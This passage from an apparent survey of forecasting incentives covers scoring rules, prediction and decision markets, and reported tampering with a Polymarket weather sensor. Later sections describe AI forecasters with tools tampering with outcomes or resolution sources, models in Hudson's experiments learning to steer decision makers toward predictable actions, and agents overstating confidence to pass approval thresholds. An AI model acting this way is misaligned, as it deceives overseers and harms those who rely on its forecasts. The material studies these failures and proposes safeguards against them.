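A forecaster that believes an event has probability 0.5 expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. It can reduce the penalty to zero by making the event certain and reporting 1, or by making it impossible and reporting 0. Either action benefits the forecaster overall if the action's downsides are equivalent to a penalty of less than 0.25. For a general belief q, making the outcome certain reduces the expected penalty by q(1 − q), which is 0.09 when q = 0.9.

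A forecaster gains much less from its first bit of influence over the outcome than from its last. Moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the expected penalty by only 0.01, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.09. If each equal increase in probability takes the same effort, a forecaster that gains by starting to interfere gains even more by continuing until the outcome is certain.

Traders can have more at stake. In the earlier logarithmic market with b = $100, the trader who moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it doesn't, a difference of $84.73. Forcing an event is most profitable when everyone else considers it unlikely. If others have moved the forecast to 0.01, a trader who makes the event certain and moves the forecast to 1 earns $460.52. The sponsor pays at most $69.31 in total, and the other traders pay the rest.

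Keeping the stakes small relative to the cost of interfering can prevent this. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who choose how hard to work on a project while trading on its success. If hard work carries a net cost or a net reward within a suitable range, both employees work as they would without the market and report truthfully. If hard work and idleness cost them the same, the market may change how hard they work, and they may misreport.

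### Scores that follow the sponsor's preferences

A market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and a company's market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. To address this problem, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied principal-aligned rules, where the principal is the sponsor who pays for the forecast. Under such a rule, no action that lowers the principal's expected utility can raise an honest forecaster's expected score.

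Under this condition, an honest forecaster's expected score must depend only on the principal's expected utility and must never fall as that utility rises. If two probability distributions were equally good for the principal but an honest forecaster scored better under one of them, the forecaster could raise its score by moving the world toward that distribution, even if this left the principal slightly worse off.

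If the principal wants a project to succeed, it is enough to add one point to the Brier score when it does. The bonus does not depend on the report, so reporting honestly is still the best strategy.

| What a forecaster who believes 0.5 does | Expected Brier score | Expected score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the project alone | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Makes it fail | 0 | 0 |
| Makes it succeed | 0 | 1 |

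With a smaller bonus, sabotage would still sometimes raise the forecaster's expected total. If the bonus is half a point, a forecaster who believes the project has a 20% chance of success expects −0.16 + 0.10 = −0.06 from reporting honestly, and does better by making the project fail. Under the log score, no finite bonus is large enough to remove this incentive, because as the probability of success rises from zero, the honest expected score at first falls faster than any fixed bonus can offset.

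With three or more outcomes, the principal also loses information. Suppose that launching on time is worth 1 to a company, launching late 0.5 and never launching 0. A certain late launch and an even chance of the other two outcomes have the same expected value, so an honest forecaster must have the same expected score for both, and for every mixture of them. Because the expected score is constant across these forecasts, the rule is not strictly proper. It rewards the forecaster for revealing the launch's expected value, but not always for revealing the probability of each outcome.

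A market scoring rule makes alignment expensive, because a bonus built into the score cancels out when the market subtracts the old forecast's score. Under the Brier score, a trader who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.1 gains 0.8 points if the project fails and loses 0.8 if it succeeds. That is a difference of 1.6 points in favor of failure, and a larger move could bring it close to 2. To offset it, the sponsor would have to promise every trader a separate bonus of 2 points for success, even if each trades only once. With ten traders and an opening forecast of 0.5, these bonuses raise the sponsor's greatest possible loss from 0.25 points to 20.25. Shi and colleagues prove that no design avoids this growth, because with n participants a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that is not.

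A developer training a model can ignore that expense, since reward points are not money. The harder problem is that the bonus rewards the model for bringing about the preferred outcome by any available means. If the developer defines success as an on-time launch, the model earns the full bonus even if the product is faulty.

### A market whose traders decide the result

In *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), Chakraborty and Das analyzed a market in which the traders also vote on the result. Their model captures an earlier experiment in which students traded on how students would rate their instructors.

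Alice and Bob each have a private signal, good or bad, about an instructor. The market's forecast opens at 0.5. Alice trades once, and then Bob may trade once. Each then votes 1 or 0, and the market settles at the average vote, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Bob stays out of the market with a known probability, in which case he votes according to his signal. If he trades, he casts whichever vote pays him most, as Alice always does.

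Suppose the market uses the Brier score and Alice raises the forecast. She now profits from a high result, so Bob knows she will vote 1. He can make the result 1 by also voting 1, or 0.5 by voting 0. Either way, he knows the result in advance, so he can move the forecast there and earn the squared distance from Alice's forecast. He therefore prefers whichever result is farther from her forecast. At 0.75 the two are equally far away, so this is the highest forecast at which he is still willing to vote with her.

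This leads to a collusive equilibrium, although the two never communicate. Alice moves the forecast to 0.75, Bob moves it to 1, and both vote 1. Alice earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625. If Alice expects Bob's signal to be bad, they do the same in the other direction. Bob's signal has no effect on his trade or his vote. The closing forecast is perfectly accurate, so its Brier penalty would not reveal a problem, but it is a poor measure of what the students thought of the instructor.

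In the other kind of equilibrium, Bob is so likely to stay out that Alice does better by predicting his honest vote. She moves the forecast to the average vote she expects, and an observer can infer her signal from it if her signal is informative about Bob's. For example, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is good, she colludes unless the probability that he stays out exceeds about 95%.

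Chakraborty and Das expect the incentive to be weak where each person has little effect on the result. They also sketch a version with extra voters who do not trade. Both kinds of equilibrium remain, but in the collusive kind, Bob's decision to agree with Alice now depends on his signal and so reveals it.

### Traders who profit from a high price

A vaccine manufacturer may trade in a market on the severity of the next flu season. If a health agency uses the closing forecast to decide how much vaccine to buy, the manufacturer profits from a high forecast whether or not it is accurate. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues analyze a logarithmic market in which such a trader, Alice, moves first and an unbiased trader, Bob, moves last.

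In the earlier example of two readings, each right 80% of the time, let b = $100 and suppose that Alice also receives $300 times the closing forecast. If her reading is low and Bob trusts her, she can gain by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.2. The lie costs her $83.18 in expected market profit but raises the closing forecast by 0.441, which is worth $132.35 to her. Bob therefore cannot assume that her reports are truthful.

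Her information can still reach the market if everyone knows about her stake. Suppose Bob takes her reading to be high only when she moves the forecast to at least 0.895. With a low reading, reporting 0.895 would cost her $132.48, slightly more than she could gain. With a high reading, reporting 0.895 instead of 0.8 costs her only $3.91. She therefore exaggerates to 0.895 when her reading is high and reports 0.2 when it is low. Bob can tell which reading she has, and he closes the market at the forecast justified by her reading and his own together.

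This works because exaggerating lowers Alice's expected score more when her signal is low. Chen and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the highest report Alice could find worthwhile with a high signal is at least as high as the highest she could find worthwhile with a low signal. Independent signals always meet this condition. Even when it is met, there may be other equilibria in which her information stays hidden.

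If Bob does not know whether Alice has a stake, a large enough stake makes some loss of information unavoidable. An unbiased Alice with a high reading would report 0.8, but a biased Alice with a low reading can make the same report, which in the example gains her $132.35 and costs her $83.18. Bob must therefore discount a report of 0.8 even when it comes from an honest trader. This gives sponsors good reason to make traders disclose their interests.

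The order of trading also matters. If Alice trades last, nobody can correct her. When the two readings conflict and together justify 0.5, she does best to close the market at 0.86.

The outside stake can also be a position in another market, the case Dimitrov and Sami studied in 2010. Suppose a trader's information is worth 8 cents in a small market and $8.23 in a larger, related one. Trading honestly in the small market first could reveal the information to competitors, who would then take the larger profit. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller, in their slides on that work (*Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives*), distinguish guarding information in this way from manipulating the outcome itself.

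A sponsor who knows a forecaster's stake exactly can cancel it. In an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony if rain seems likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the rental is worth $10 to the forecaster, the mayor can subtract $10 from the forecaster's pay whenever the forecast leads to a rental. The forecaster's net payoff is then just the proper score.

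If the mayor underestimates the stake by $1, the forecaster again has a reason to misreport, but only when their belief is near the threshold for renting the hall. Suppose that threshold is 0.5 and the forecaster's pay falls by $100 times the Brier penalty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.45 gains $1 by reporting 0.5 and loses only 25 cents in expected pay. One who believes it is 0.35 would lose $2.25 in expected pay, so they report honestly. Boutilier proves general limits on such misreporting, which are tighter when the scoring rule curves more sharply near the threshold.

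Another proposal, by Huang and Shoham, is to limit how much each person can trade. Di and colleagues point out that such limits can also stop honest traders from revealing everything they know.

### Suspected tampering on Polymarket

Bettors can also tamper with the measurement that decides a bet. In April 2026, a user of the prediction market Polymarket bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 64 degrees Fahrenheit on April 15. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports a profit of $21,398, which implies a market probability of about 0.6%. The market relied on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to the firm Bubblemaps, no other station in the area recorded the spike, and the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size.

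*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that Polymarket users twice won bets in April on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris. Betting on each day's temperature was more than double the usual volume (*France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, Insurance Journal, 2026). After technicians inspected the station, France's weather service filed a police complaint for tampering. The physical and trading evidence is strong, but these reports do not establish who interfered with the sensor or how.

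Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, so each bet still depends on a single device. Using the median reading from several stations would have been safer, since other nearby stations showed no spike. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the platform in July.

A bettor who can warm the thermometer used to settle a weather bet can influence the result without controlling the weather. People sometimes assume that such bets are safe because nobody controls the weather. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) makes a similar point about Kalshi, which in August began using The Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather markets.

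Trading on secret information is better documented than tampering. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites an estimate of $143 million in anomalous profits on Polymarket over two years. An insider who only knows the result makes the price more accurate, but changing the result harms whoever depended on it. The same person may be able to do both. US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The soldier took part in the raid, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026), but the charge concerns the use of information, not any change to the operation. *ForesightFlow* also finds that documented insider cases typically involve questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Someone who controls the timing could decide such a bet with a short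 delay.

### AI forecasters with tools

There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI agent tampering with a result or a data source to win a bet or improve a forecasting score. But the incentive could be stronger for an AI agent than for a person. Someone tempted to heat a temperature sensor to win a bet has to consider the effort and the risk of prison. If a model's reward is only its score, making the outcome even slightly more predictable would raise that reward, unless the developer adds a penalty for interference.

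The agent's tools determine what it can do about this. An agent that can send messages could persuade the people who will decide the event, or pressure whoever reports it. Even an innocent question to a company about a planned launch might change the plan. An agent that can trade can acquire a stake in the result, and if the question is about a market price, its trades can change the answer directly. If the question resolves from a public web page that the agent can edit, it can change the recorded result without affecting the event. Operators can protect against such edits by resolving questions from several independent sources.

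A read-only research environment, in which the agent can search and read but cannot post, trade or edit, removes these direct routes. Live web access is not fully read-only, because a web request can submit a form and opening a page can add to its view count, which matters if the question is about the page's popularity. A stored archive, such as the dated news articles that the AlphaBet agent searches, removes these routes too. Even then, a published forecast can influence the outcome, and an operator with a stake in the outcome, such as a bet, can alter the agent's forecast before publishing it.

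## Forecasts that decide what gets done

People often want forecasts of what will happen if they take a particular action. A company choosing between two plans may ask how likely each is to succeed. It sees the result of only the plan it carries out, so it can score only that plan's forecast. But the company also uses the forecasts to choose the plan, so a forecaster can influence which of its forecasts will be scored. The forecaster may gain by misreporting even if it has no other influence on the plans and does not care whether they succeed.

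### Running down the better plan

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), the first formal analysis of this problem. The better of two plans succeeds with probability 0.5 and the worse with probability 0.25. The decision maker carries out whichever plan has the higher forecast and scores that plan's forecast with the log score.

| Forecast for the better plan | Forecast for the worse plan | Plan carried out | Expected log score |
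|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | Better | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (honest) | Worse | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56 |

The forecaster raises its expected score by giving the better plan a falsely low forecast, which halves the chance of success. The false forecast carries no penalty because nobody tests it. The scored forecast is exactly honest, so a calibration check on scored forecasts would not reveal the lie.

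The forecaster prefers the worse plan because its result is easier to predict. For example, a forecaster advising a doctor would expect a perfect score if the doctor chose a treatment that was certain to fail, but a lower score if the doctor chose one that cures 40% of patients. The conflict disappears if every available plan is more likely to succeed than to fail, because the best plan is then also the most predictable.

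### The impossibility result

A decision rule specifies how to choose among several actions based on forecasts about them. The decision maker in the example uses the max rule, which always selects the action with the most attractive forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when combined with the max rule.

A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the names of the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged, as with the Brier and log scores. Such a rule contains no information about which outcome the decision maker wants. A rule is quasi-strictly proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, the reports with the best expected score lead to the action the decision maker would choose with the same knowledge and state the forecaster's true belief about that action. The forecaster must also gain nothing by lying about the other actions, though it need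 not be penalized for doing so.

The proof is short when there are only two outcomes. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecaster expects the same score from an event with probability 0.25 as from one with probability 0.75. The expected honest score G is strictly convex, so it is lower at 0.5, halfway between them. The forecaster therefore expects a higher score if the decision maker takes an action with a 0.25 chance of success than if it takes one with a 0.5 chance. The forecaster can get the worse action chosen by giving the better one a forecast below 0.25.

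*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) recounts a second negative result from Othman and Sandholm. If the decision rule is deterministic, no scoring rule, symmetric or not, can make honest forecasts strictly best for all the actions at once. Three repairs get around these results by randomizing the decision, giving up symmetry, or using more than one forecaster.

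### Decision markets

In 1999 Hanson proposed the decision market, a set of prediction markets with one for each possible action. The decision maker chooses an action based on the closing forecasts, settles the market for that action and cancels all trades in the others.

Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A manager will hire one of two developers, and markets put the weaker candidate's chance of finishing a project on time at 60% and the stronger candidate's at 80%. A trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader is honest, the manager hires the stronger candidate and cancels the trade on the weaker one, the only trade on which the trader expected a profit. If the trader corrects the weaker candidate's forecast to 70% but also pushes the stronger candidate's below 70%, the manager hires the weaker one. Under the Brier score,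 the trader then expects to gain (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 points for the correction, and the manager cancels the false trade.

A trader can profit from bad news about an action by getting the decision maker to take it. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the markets give an investment in solar energy a 2/3 chance of profit and one in wind energy a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. The company would benefit from knowing this, because it should switch to wind, but the trader is paid for correcting the solar forecast only if the company invests in solar. The trader therefore corrects the solar forecast to 1/3 and falsely lowers the wind forecast to 0, so that the company still chooses solar.

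### Random choices and weighted scores

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the decision maker choose at random, with some positive probability for every action. When the decision maker takes an action that had probability d, it divides the forecaster's score for that action by d. A forecast that has one chance in a hundred of facing a test then counts a hundred times as much when it does. In the expected score, the probability and the weight cancel:

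d × (1/d) × (expected score for the action) = expected score for the action.

The forecaster's total expected score is therefore the same as if the decision maker tried every action and scored every forecast, so the forecaster cannot gain by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect a question the assistant rarely grades unless it is worth correspondingly more marks.

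Without this randomness, a scoring rule cannot make honesty the uniquely best choice for every forecast. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take. Any given report has the same expected score for both of them, so the same report is best for both, and it cannot match both beliefs. The forecasters do not need to know each action's probability in advance, but they must trust that it is above zero.

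This repair makes the payments vary widely. Before weighting, a trader in the hiring example who moves the weaker candidate's forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 earns 0.07 Brier points if that candidate finishes on time and loses 0.13 otherwise. The table shows how the payments grow as the manager becomes less likely to hire that candidate.

| Probability of hiring the weaker candidate | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Expected payment | Standard deviation |
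|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 7 | −13 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 70 | −130 | 0.01 | 2.92 |

When the manager hires the weaker candidate only 1% of the time, the standard deviation of the payments, which measures how far a typical payment is from the average, is 92 times the expected payment. A developer who used these payments as a training signal would need about 34,000 hiring decisions before the average payment was twice its standard error, compared with about 340 if the manager always hired the weaker candidate.

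The sponsor also takes on more risk. A weight of 100 raises its greatest possible loss in the earlier logarithmic market from $69.31 to $6,931. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss has no limit if an action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero.

The weights can also be built into securities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a contract that pays only if the decision maker takes a particular action and it succeeds. If the action has probability d of being taken, the contract pays $1/d instead of $1. For a candidate with a 1% chance of being hired, a contract that costs 60 cents would pay $100 if the candidate is hired and finishes on time. A trader who believes the candidate has a 70% chance of finishing on time values the contract at 70 cents, even though the trader expects to lose the 60 cents 99.3% of the time. Traders pay their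 greatest possible loss in advance, so the sponsor does not have to collect debts afterwards.

The decision maker must also be willing to take actions that the forecasters predict will turn out badly. A manager may accept a 1% chance of hiring the weaker candidate, but a hospital could not give a few patients a treatment that it expects to kill them. If the forecasters doubt that the decision maker would take such an action, they have no reason to forecast its results honestly.

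Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, found that simulated agents can learn from weighted scores in a repeated choice problem where each agent holds part of the relevant information. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a method that doesn't require a random decision. The decision maker has some evidence of its own, such as a noisy test of one product, and asks the agents to forecast what that evidence shows. It can score these forecasts whatever it decides, so the agents gain nothing by influencing the decision. In simulations, the agents learned to perform about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. The method requires private evidence that is independent of the agents' own, and the decision maker has to work out what a forecast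 of that evidence implies about each action.

### Paying the forecaster in shares

A second repair is to reward the forecaster when the chosen plan succeeds. In the example of the two plans, adding Shi and colleagues' one-point bonus for success to the Brier score is enough. An honest forecaster then expects 0.25 points if the decision maker carries out the better plan and 0.0625 if it carries out the worse one. The impossibility result does not apply to this rule because the rule is not symmetric.

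In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They prove that, apart from edge cases, every scoring rule that makes honesty optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project.

Suppose a full share pays $1 if the plan succeeds, and the price per share rises in proportion to the amount the expert has bought, reaching 50 cents at half a share and $1 at a full share. An expert who believes the recommended plan has a 0.5 chance of success buys half a share. This costs 12.5 cents and is worth 25 cents on average, for an expected profit of 12.5 cents. Recommending the plan with a 0.25 chance would have given an expected profit of only 3.1 cents. The size of the purchase reveals the expert's estimate of the chance of success,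 and the expected profit is higher for the better recommendation. These payments are half of the Brier score with the one-point bonus.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value to the decision maker. Suppose one plan is certain to earn $1 million, and another is equally likely to earn nothing or $2 million. Shares in the two plans are worth the same, so the expert has no incentive to reveal which plan it is recommending. Any extra payment for describing the risk correctly would tempt the expert to recommend plans that are easy to describe. A decision maker who needs to know the probability of a disaster must therefore either get it another way or include the disaster's full cost in the value of the shares.

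The same logic applies to several experts. No expert may profit when the project fails, so nobody can bet against it by selling shares they do not own. Experts whose information turns out to be useless still expect a profit, which makes the method more expensive than a prediction market.

Hudson objects that the decision maker must state its preferences over all outcomes in advance, which is difficult outside simple cases. The method can also fail if the chosen action changes what the decision maker wants or whether it can report the result honestly. For example, an AI adviser rewarded when its user reports being satisfied could recommend whatever makes the user easy to satisfy.

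### Zero-sum scoring

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and the deterministic decision but uses two or more forecasters and, like Kilgour and Gerchak, subtracts the others' average score from each one's own. If the decision maker takes action a and outcome o follows, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, o) − (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of s(pⱼ,ₐ, o) over the other forecasters j.

Here n is the number of forecasters, pᵢ,ₐ is forecaster i's report for action a, and s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score such as the log score. The scores always add up to zero. An easily predictable action raises everyone's ordinary score equally, so it benefits nobody.

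The decision maker uses an optimistic version of the max rule. For each action it considers only the most favorable forecast, and it takes the action whose most favorable forecast is best. Hudson proves that this combination is quasi-strictly proper for any number of forecasters from two upwards. The proof is easiest to follow with two forecasters, Alice and Bob:

1. In equilibrium, both expect a score of zero. Either of them could guarantee zero by copying the other, and since the scores add up to zero, neither can expect more.
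2. Nobody makes an action look better than the best action really is. If Alice did, and the decision maker took the overrated action, Bob could state its true probability. The decision maker would still act on Alice's more favorable forecast, and Bob would outscore her. He would then expect more than zero, which step 1 rules out.
3. Nobody underrates the best action. If Alice did, Bob could state its true probability. No other forecast would be more favorable, so the decision maker would take the best action, and Bob would again outscore Alice.

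In the two-plan example, suppose Alice and Bob both put the better plan at 0.2, so the decision maker carries out the worse one. Both score zero. If Bob changes his forecast to 0.5, the decision maker switches to the better plan, and Bob expects to beat Alice by 0.22 points under the log score. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium if they have no side agreement.

Forecasts for actions not taken can still be inaccurate, but only within limits. If Alice gives the worse plan a 0.001 chance when its true chance is 0.25, Bob can report 0.51 for it, which leads the decision maker to carry it out. Bob's forecast is also wrong, but he expects to beat Alice by about 1.02 points.

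Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. If a symmetric scoring rule and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper, the scoring rule must be zero-sum. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that developers must build them in. The theorem does not cover payment in shares, which is not symmetric, and it leaves the decision maker a choice of decision rules.

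An optimistic decision maker ignores every unfavorable forecast, which may be hard to accept when forecasters disagree. With two forecasters, the decision maker can average their forecasts if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With more than two, a single honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to expose the others' lies. The decision maker can also take an action on which the forecasts differ whenever there is one. This makes it strictly best for forecasters to be honest about every action, but it works only if the forecasts have no errors, because otherwise even slight noise would determine which action is taken.

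A decision maker who also wants reliable forecasts for the next-best actions can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable. The forecaster then does strictly best by being honest about all of those actions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, the decision maker never has to risk taking an action that is forecast to be disastrous.

The actions also need detailed descriptions. Someone who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without specifying the dish, leaves the forecaster free to influence what they order. This detail can make the list very long, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half to keep. This finds the best of 1,024 actions in ten comparisons.

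### When the forecasters know different things

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster may want the decision maker to take the action its rival is most wrong about.

Suppose that Alice and Bob both know that a familiar plan has a 0.5 chance of success. Alice has studied a new plan and knows that its chance is 0.45, while Bob, who has not studied it, estimates 0.2. If both are honest, the decision maker carries out the familiar plan and both score zero. If Alice instead reports 0.51 for the new plan, an optimistic decision maker carries it out. Under the Brier score, her exaggeration lowers her expected score by 0.0036 points, but Bob's error lowers his by 0.0625, so she expects a net gain of about 0.059.

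The harm can be greater if the decision maker averages the forecasts. Suppose Alice knows the new plan has only a 0.2 chance of success, and Bob puts it at 0.45. Alice reports her forecast for the new plan honestly but claims the familiar plan has a 0.1 chance. The averages are 0.325 for the new plan and 0.30 for the familiar one, so the decision maker carries out the new plan. Alice gains 0.0625 points, and the chance of success falls from the familiar plan's 0.5 to 0.2. In both cases, honest reporting by both forecasters is not an equilibrium.

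Hudson considers the assumption less troubling when both forecasts come from the same model, since they draw on the same knowledge. The forecasters can also have different jobs. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which one expert recommends an action and receives a share of its value, while another forecasts the result and receives a Brier score. The forecasting expert cannot overrule the recommendation, so it has no reason to lie about how the action will turn out.

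### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial environment with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The decision maker had random preferences and usually chose the action with the highest expected value.

Hudson trained the forecasting models to minimize cross-entropy loss (the negative log score). The training algorithm accounted for how each forecast changed the decision maker's choice, so it could directly reward a model for influencing that choice. The first experiment compared this ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, each model competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson produced two different forecasts from the same model by switching off random parts of the network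 (dropout) and scored them against each other.

Models with ordinary training became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and when it fell, the decision maker's results stopped improving. The models had learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions. In both zero-sum versions, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

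In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker's choice and tried to train them to stop. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as preventing the training algorithm from rewarding influence on the choice. This is to be expected, because the two methods adjust the model in almost the same way. Competition between two different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more fully, which Hudson suggests is because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions during training.

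The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more forecasters. They show that zero-sum scoring can prevent manipulation even when the training algorithm directly rewards it. However, the environment was tiny, and both forecasts always came from one model, so the experiments provide little evidence about competing systems with different information.

### A forecaster that can also act

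All three repairs assume that the forecaster can influence the world only through the decision. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and contrast it with the work of Shi and colleagues, whose forecasters can take actions of their own. An AI agent with tools might be able to change the result of the chosen action after the decision maker has committed to it.

Zero-sum scoring removes forecasters' general preference for predictable outcomes, but it gives those who disagree opposite stakes in the result. Suppose Alice gives the chosen plan a 0.8 chance of success and Bob gives it 0.6. Under the Brier score, Alice gains 0.12 points from Bob if the plan succeeds and loses 0.28 to him if it fails. She would therefore benefit from helping the plan, and Bob would benefit from sabotaging it.

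If their forecasts are identical, neither has a stake in the outcome. But a forecaster that can act can create a difference between them. Alice might secretly toss a coin to decide whether to force the plan to succeed or fail, then report 1 or 0 accordingly. Bob cannot predict the coin, so his best report is 0.5, and Alice beats him by 0.25 points either way. Bob doesn't know what Alice intends, so the assumption of shared knowledge also fails.

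Weighted scores increase the temptation. In the hiring example, 0.2 points ordinarily depend on whether the weaker candidate finishes on time. If the manager hires that candidate after giving them only a 1% chance of being hired, 20 points depend on it. Shares at least give every forecaster a reason to help the project, but like Shi and colleagues' bonus, they also reward success achieved by means the decision maker would not approve of.

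### Confidence thresholds for AI agents

Some AI agents state how confident they are before they act, and go ahead without human approval only if their confidence is high enough. A coding agent might say that it is 92% sure a change to a program is correct. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze an agent whose training rewards both accurate confidence reports and completed tasks. Its payoff is

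w_C × (Brier score of the report) + w_A × R × (probability of approval).

Here w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy, and R is the reward for the task. The agent's stake in approval, measured in Brier points, is w_A × R / w_C.

Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 0.7 and it needs to report at least 0.9 to proceed. Reporting 0.9 raises its expected Brier penalty by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, so it gains by overstating its confidence whenever its stake is greater than 0.04. More generally, it overstates its confidence on every task whose true chance of success is below the threshold by less than the square root of the stake.

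| Stake in approval (Brier points) | Lowest true confidence at which reporting 0.9 pays |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.81 | 0 |

With the figures in the second column, the agent is indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. Since the Brier penalty is never more than 1, even a modest-looking reward for completing tasks can easily outweigh it.

If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report, the agent exaggerates by a smaller amount on many tasks. For a true confidence p and a small stake, its best report is approximately

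p + (w_A R / 2w_C) × q′(p),

where q′(p) is how steeply the chance of approval rises at p. With a stake of 0.1 and an approval chance that rises by two percentage points for each extra point of stated confidence, an agent with a true confidence of 0.7 reports 0.8. For other proper scores, the curvature G″(p) takes the place of the 2. Under the log score, the same agent would report only about 0.74.

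Lovén and colleagues call their main result a trilemma. If some tasks are too uncertain to pass the threshold honestly, no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report its true confidence and always proceed without approval. An agent can give up any one of these, for example by attempting an easier version of the task that it can honestly call safe. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honestly reported confidence of 0.7 does not pass a threshold of 0.9. The analysis adds an account of how much the agent exaggerates and what an overseer can do about it.

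An overseer who knows the stake can raise the threshold to compensate. If the stake is 0.04, requiring a report of at least 0.9 lets through only tasks with at least a 0.7 chance of success. The agent will exaggerate on every task with a chance between 0.7 and 0.9, but the right tasks will pass. This method fails when the stake is large. If the overseer wants at least a 0.9 chance of success, no threshold works once the stake exceeds 0.01, because some agents with a lower chance would gain even by claiming certainty. The calculation also assumes that the stake is the same for every task.

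Checking reports against results takes many observations. By a standard statistical bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.2 with a 5% risk of error in each direction, but an exaggeration of 0.05 takes about 2,400. Even a very large check would miss some misreporting. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a 0.99 chance of success and half have a 0.85 chance. If it reports 0.92 every time, its reports match its overall success rate, and all of its tasks pass a threshold of 0.9, including those with a 0.85 chance.

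### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to the same task and a reward formula picks the best one. They ran 540 configurations and compared stated confidence with each task's actual probability of success, so an agent could not look calibrated by giving every task the same confidence.

Lovén and colleagues confirmed all five hypotheses they tested, with effects of between 1.10 and 5.35 standard deviations. Even the smallest is large by the usual conventions. The largest come from treating each answer as a separate observation, which they acknowledge makes effects look bigger than averaging over tasks would. The results held when they repeated the experiment on two more families of open-weight models, following a plan they had fixed in advance. They also mapped the combinations of helpfulness,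 calibration and autonomy that the models could reach, and found a plateau consistent with the theory's prediction that exaggeration eventually stops growing.

The experiment is good evidence that choosing answers by this kind of reward favors exaggerated confidence. It is weaker evidence about what a model would learn from such a reward, because best-of-N selection only chooses among answers the model already produces.

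### Keeping confidence reports honest

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up some autonomy. In the first, the overseer decides in advance which kinds of task the agent may handle alone. The agent hands any other task, and any on which its confidence is too low, to a person or a more capable system. This preserves the value of the difficult tasks if whoever takes over can do them well. But the agent still has the same incentive to exaggerate, so the solution works only if the agreement can be enforced, which Lovén and colleagues assume.

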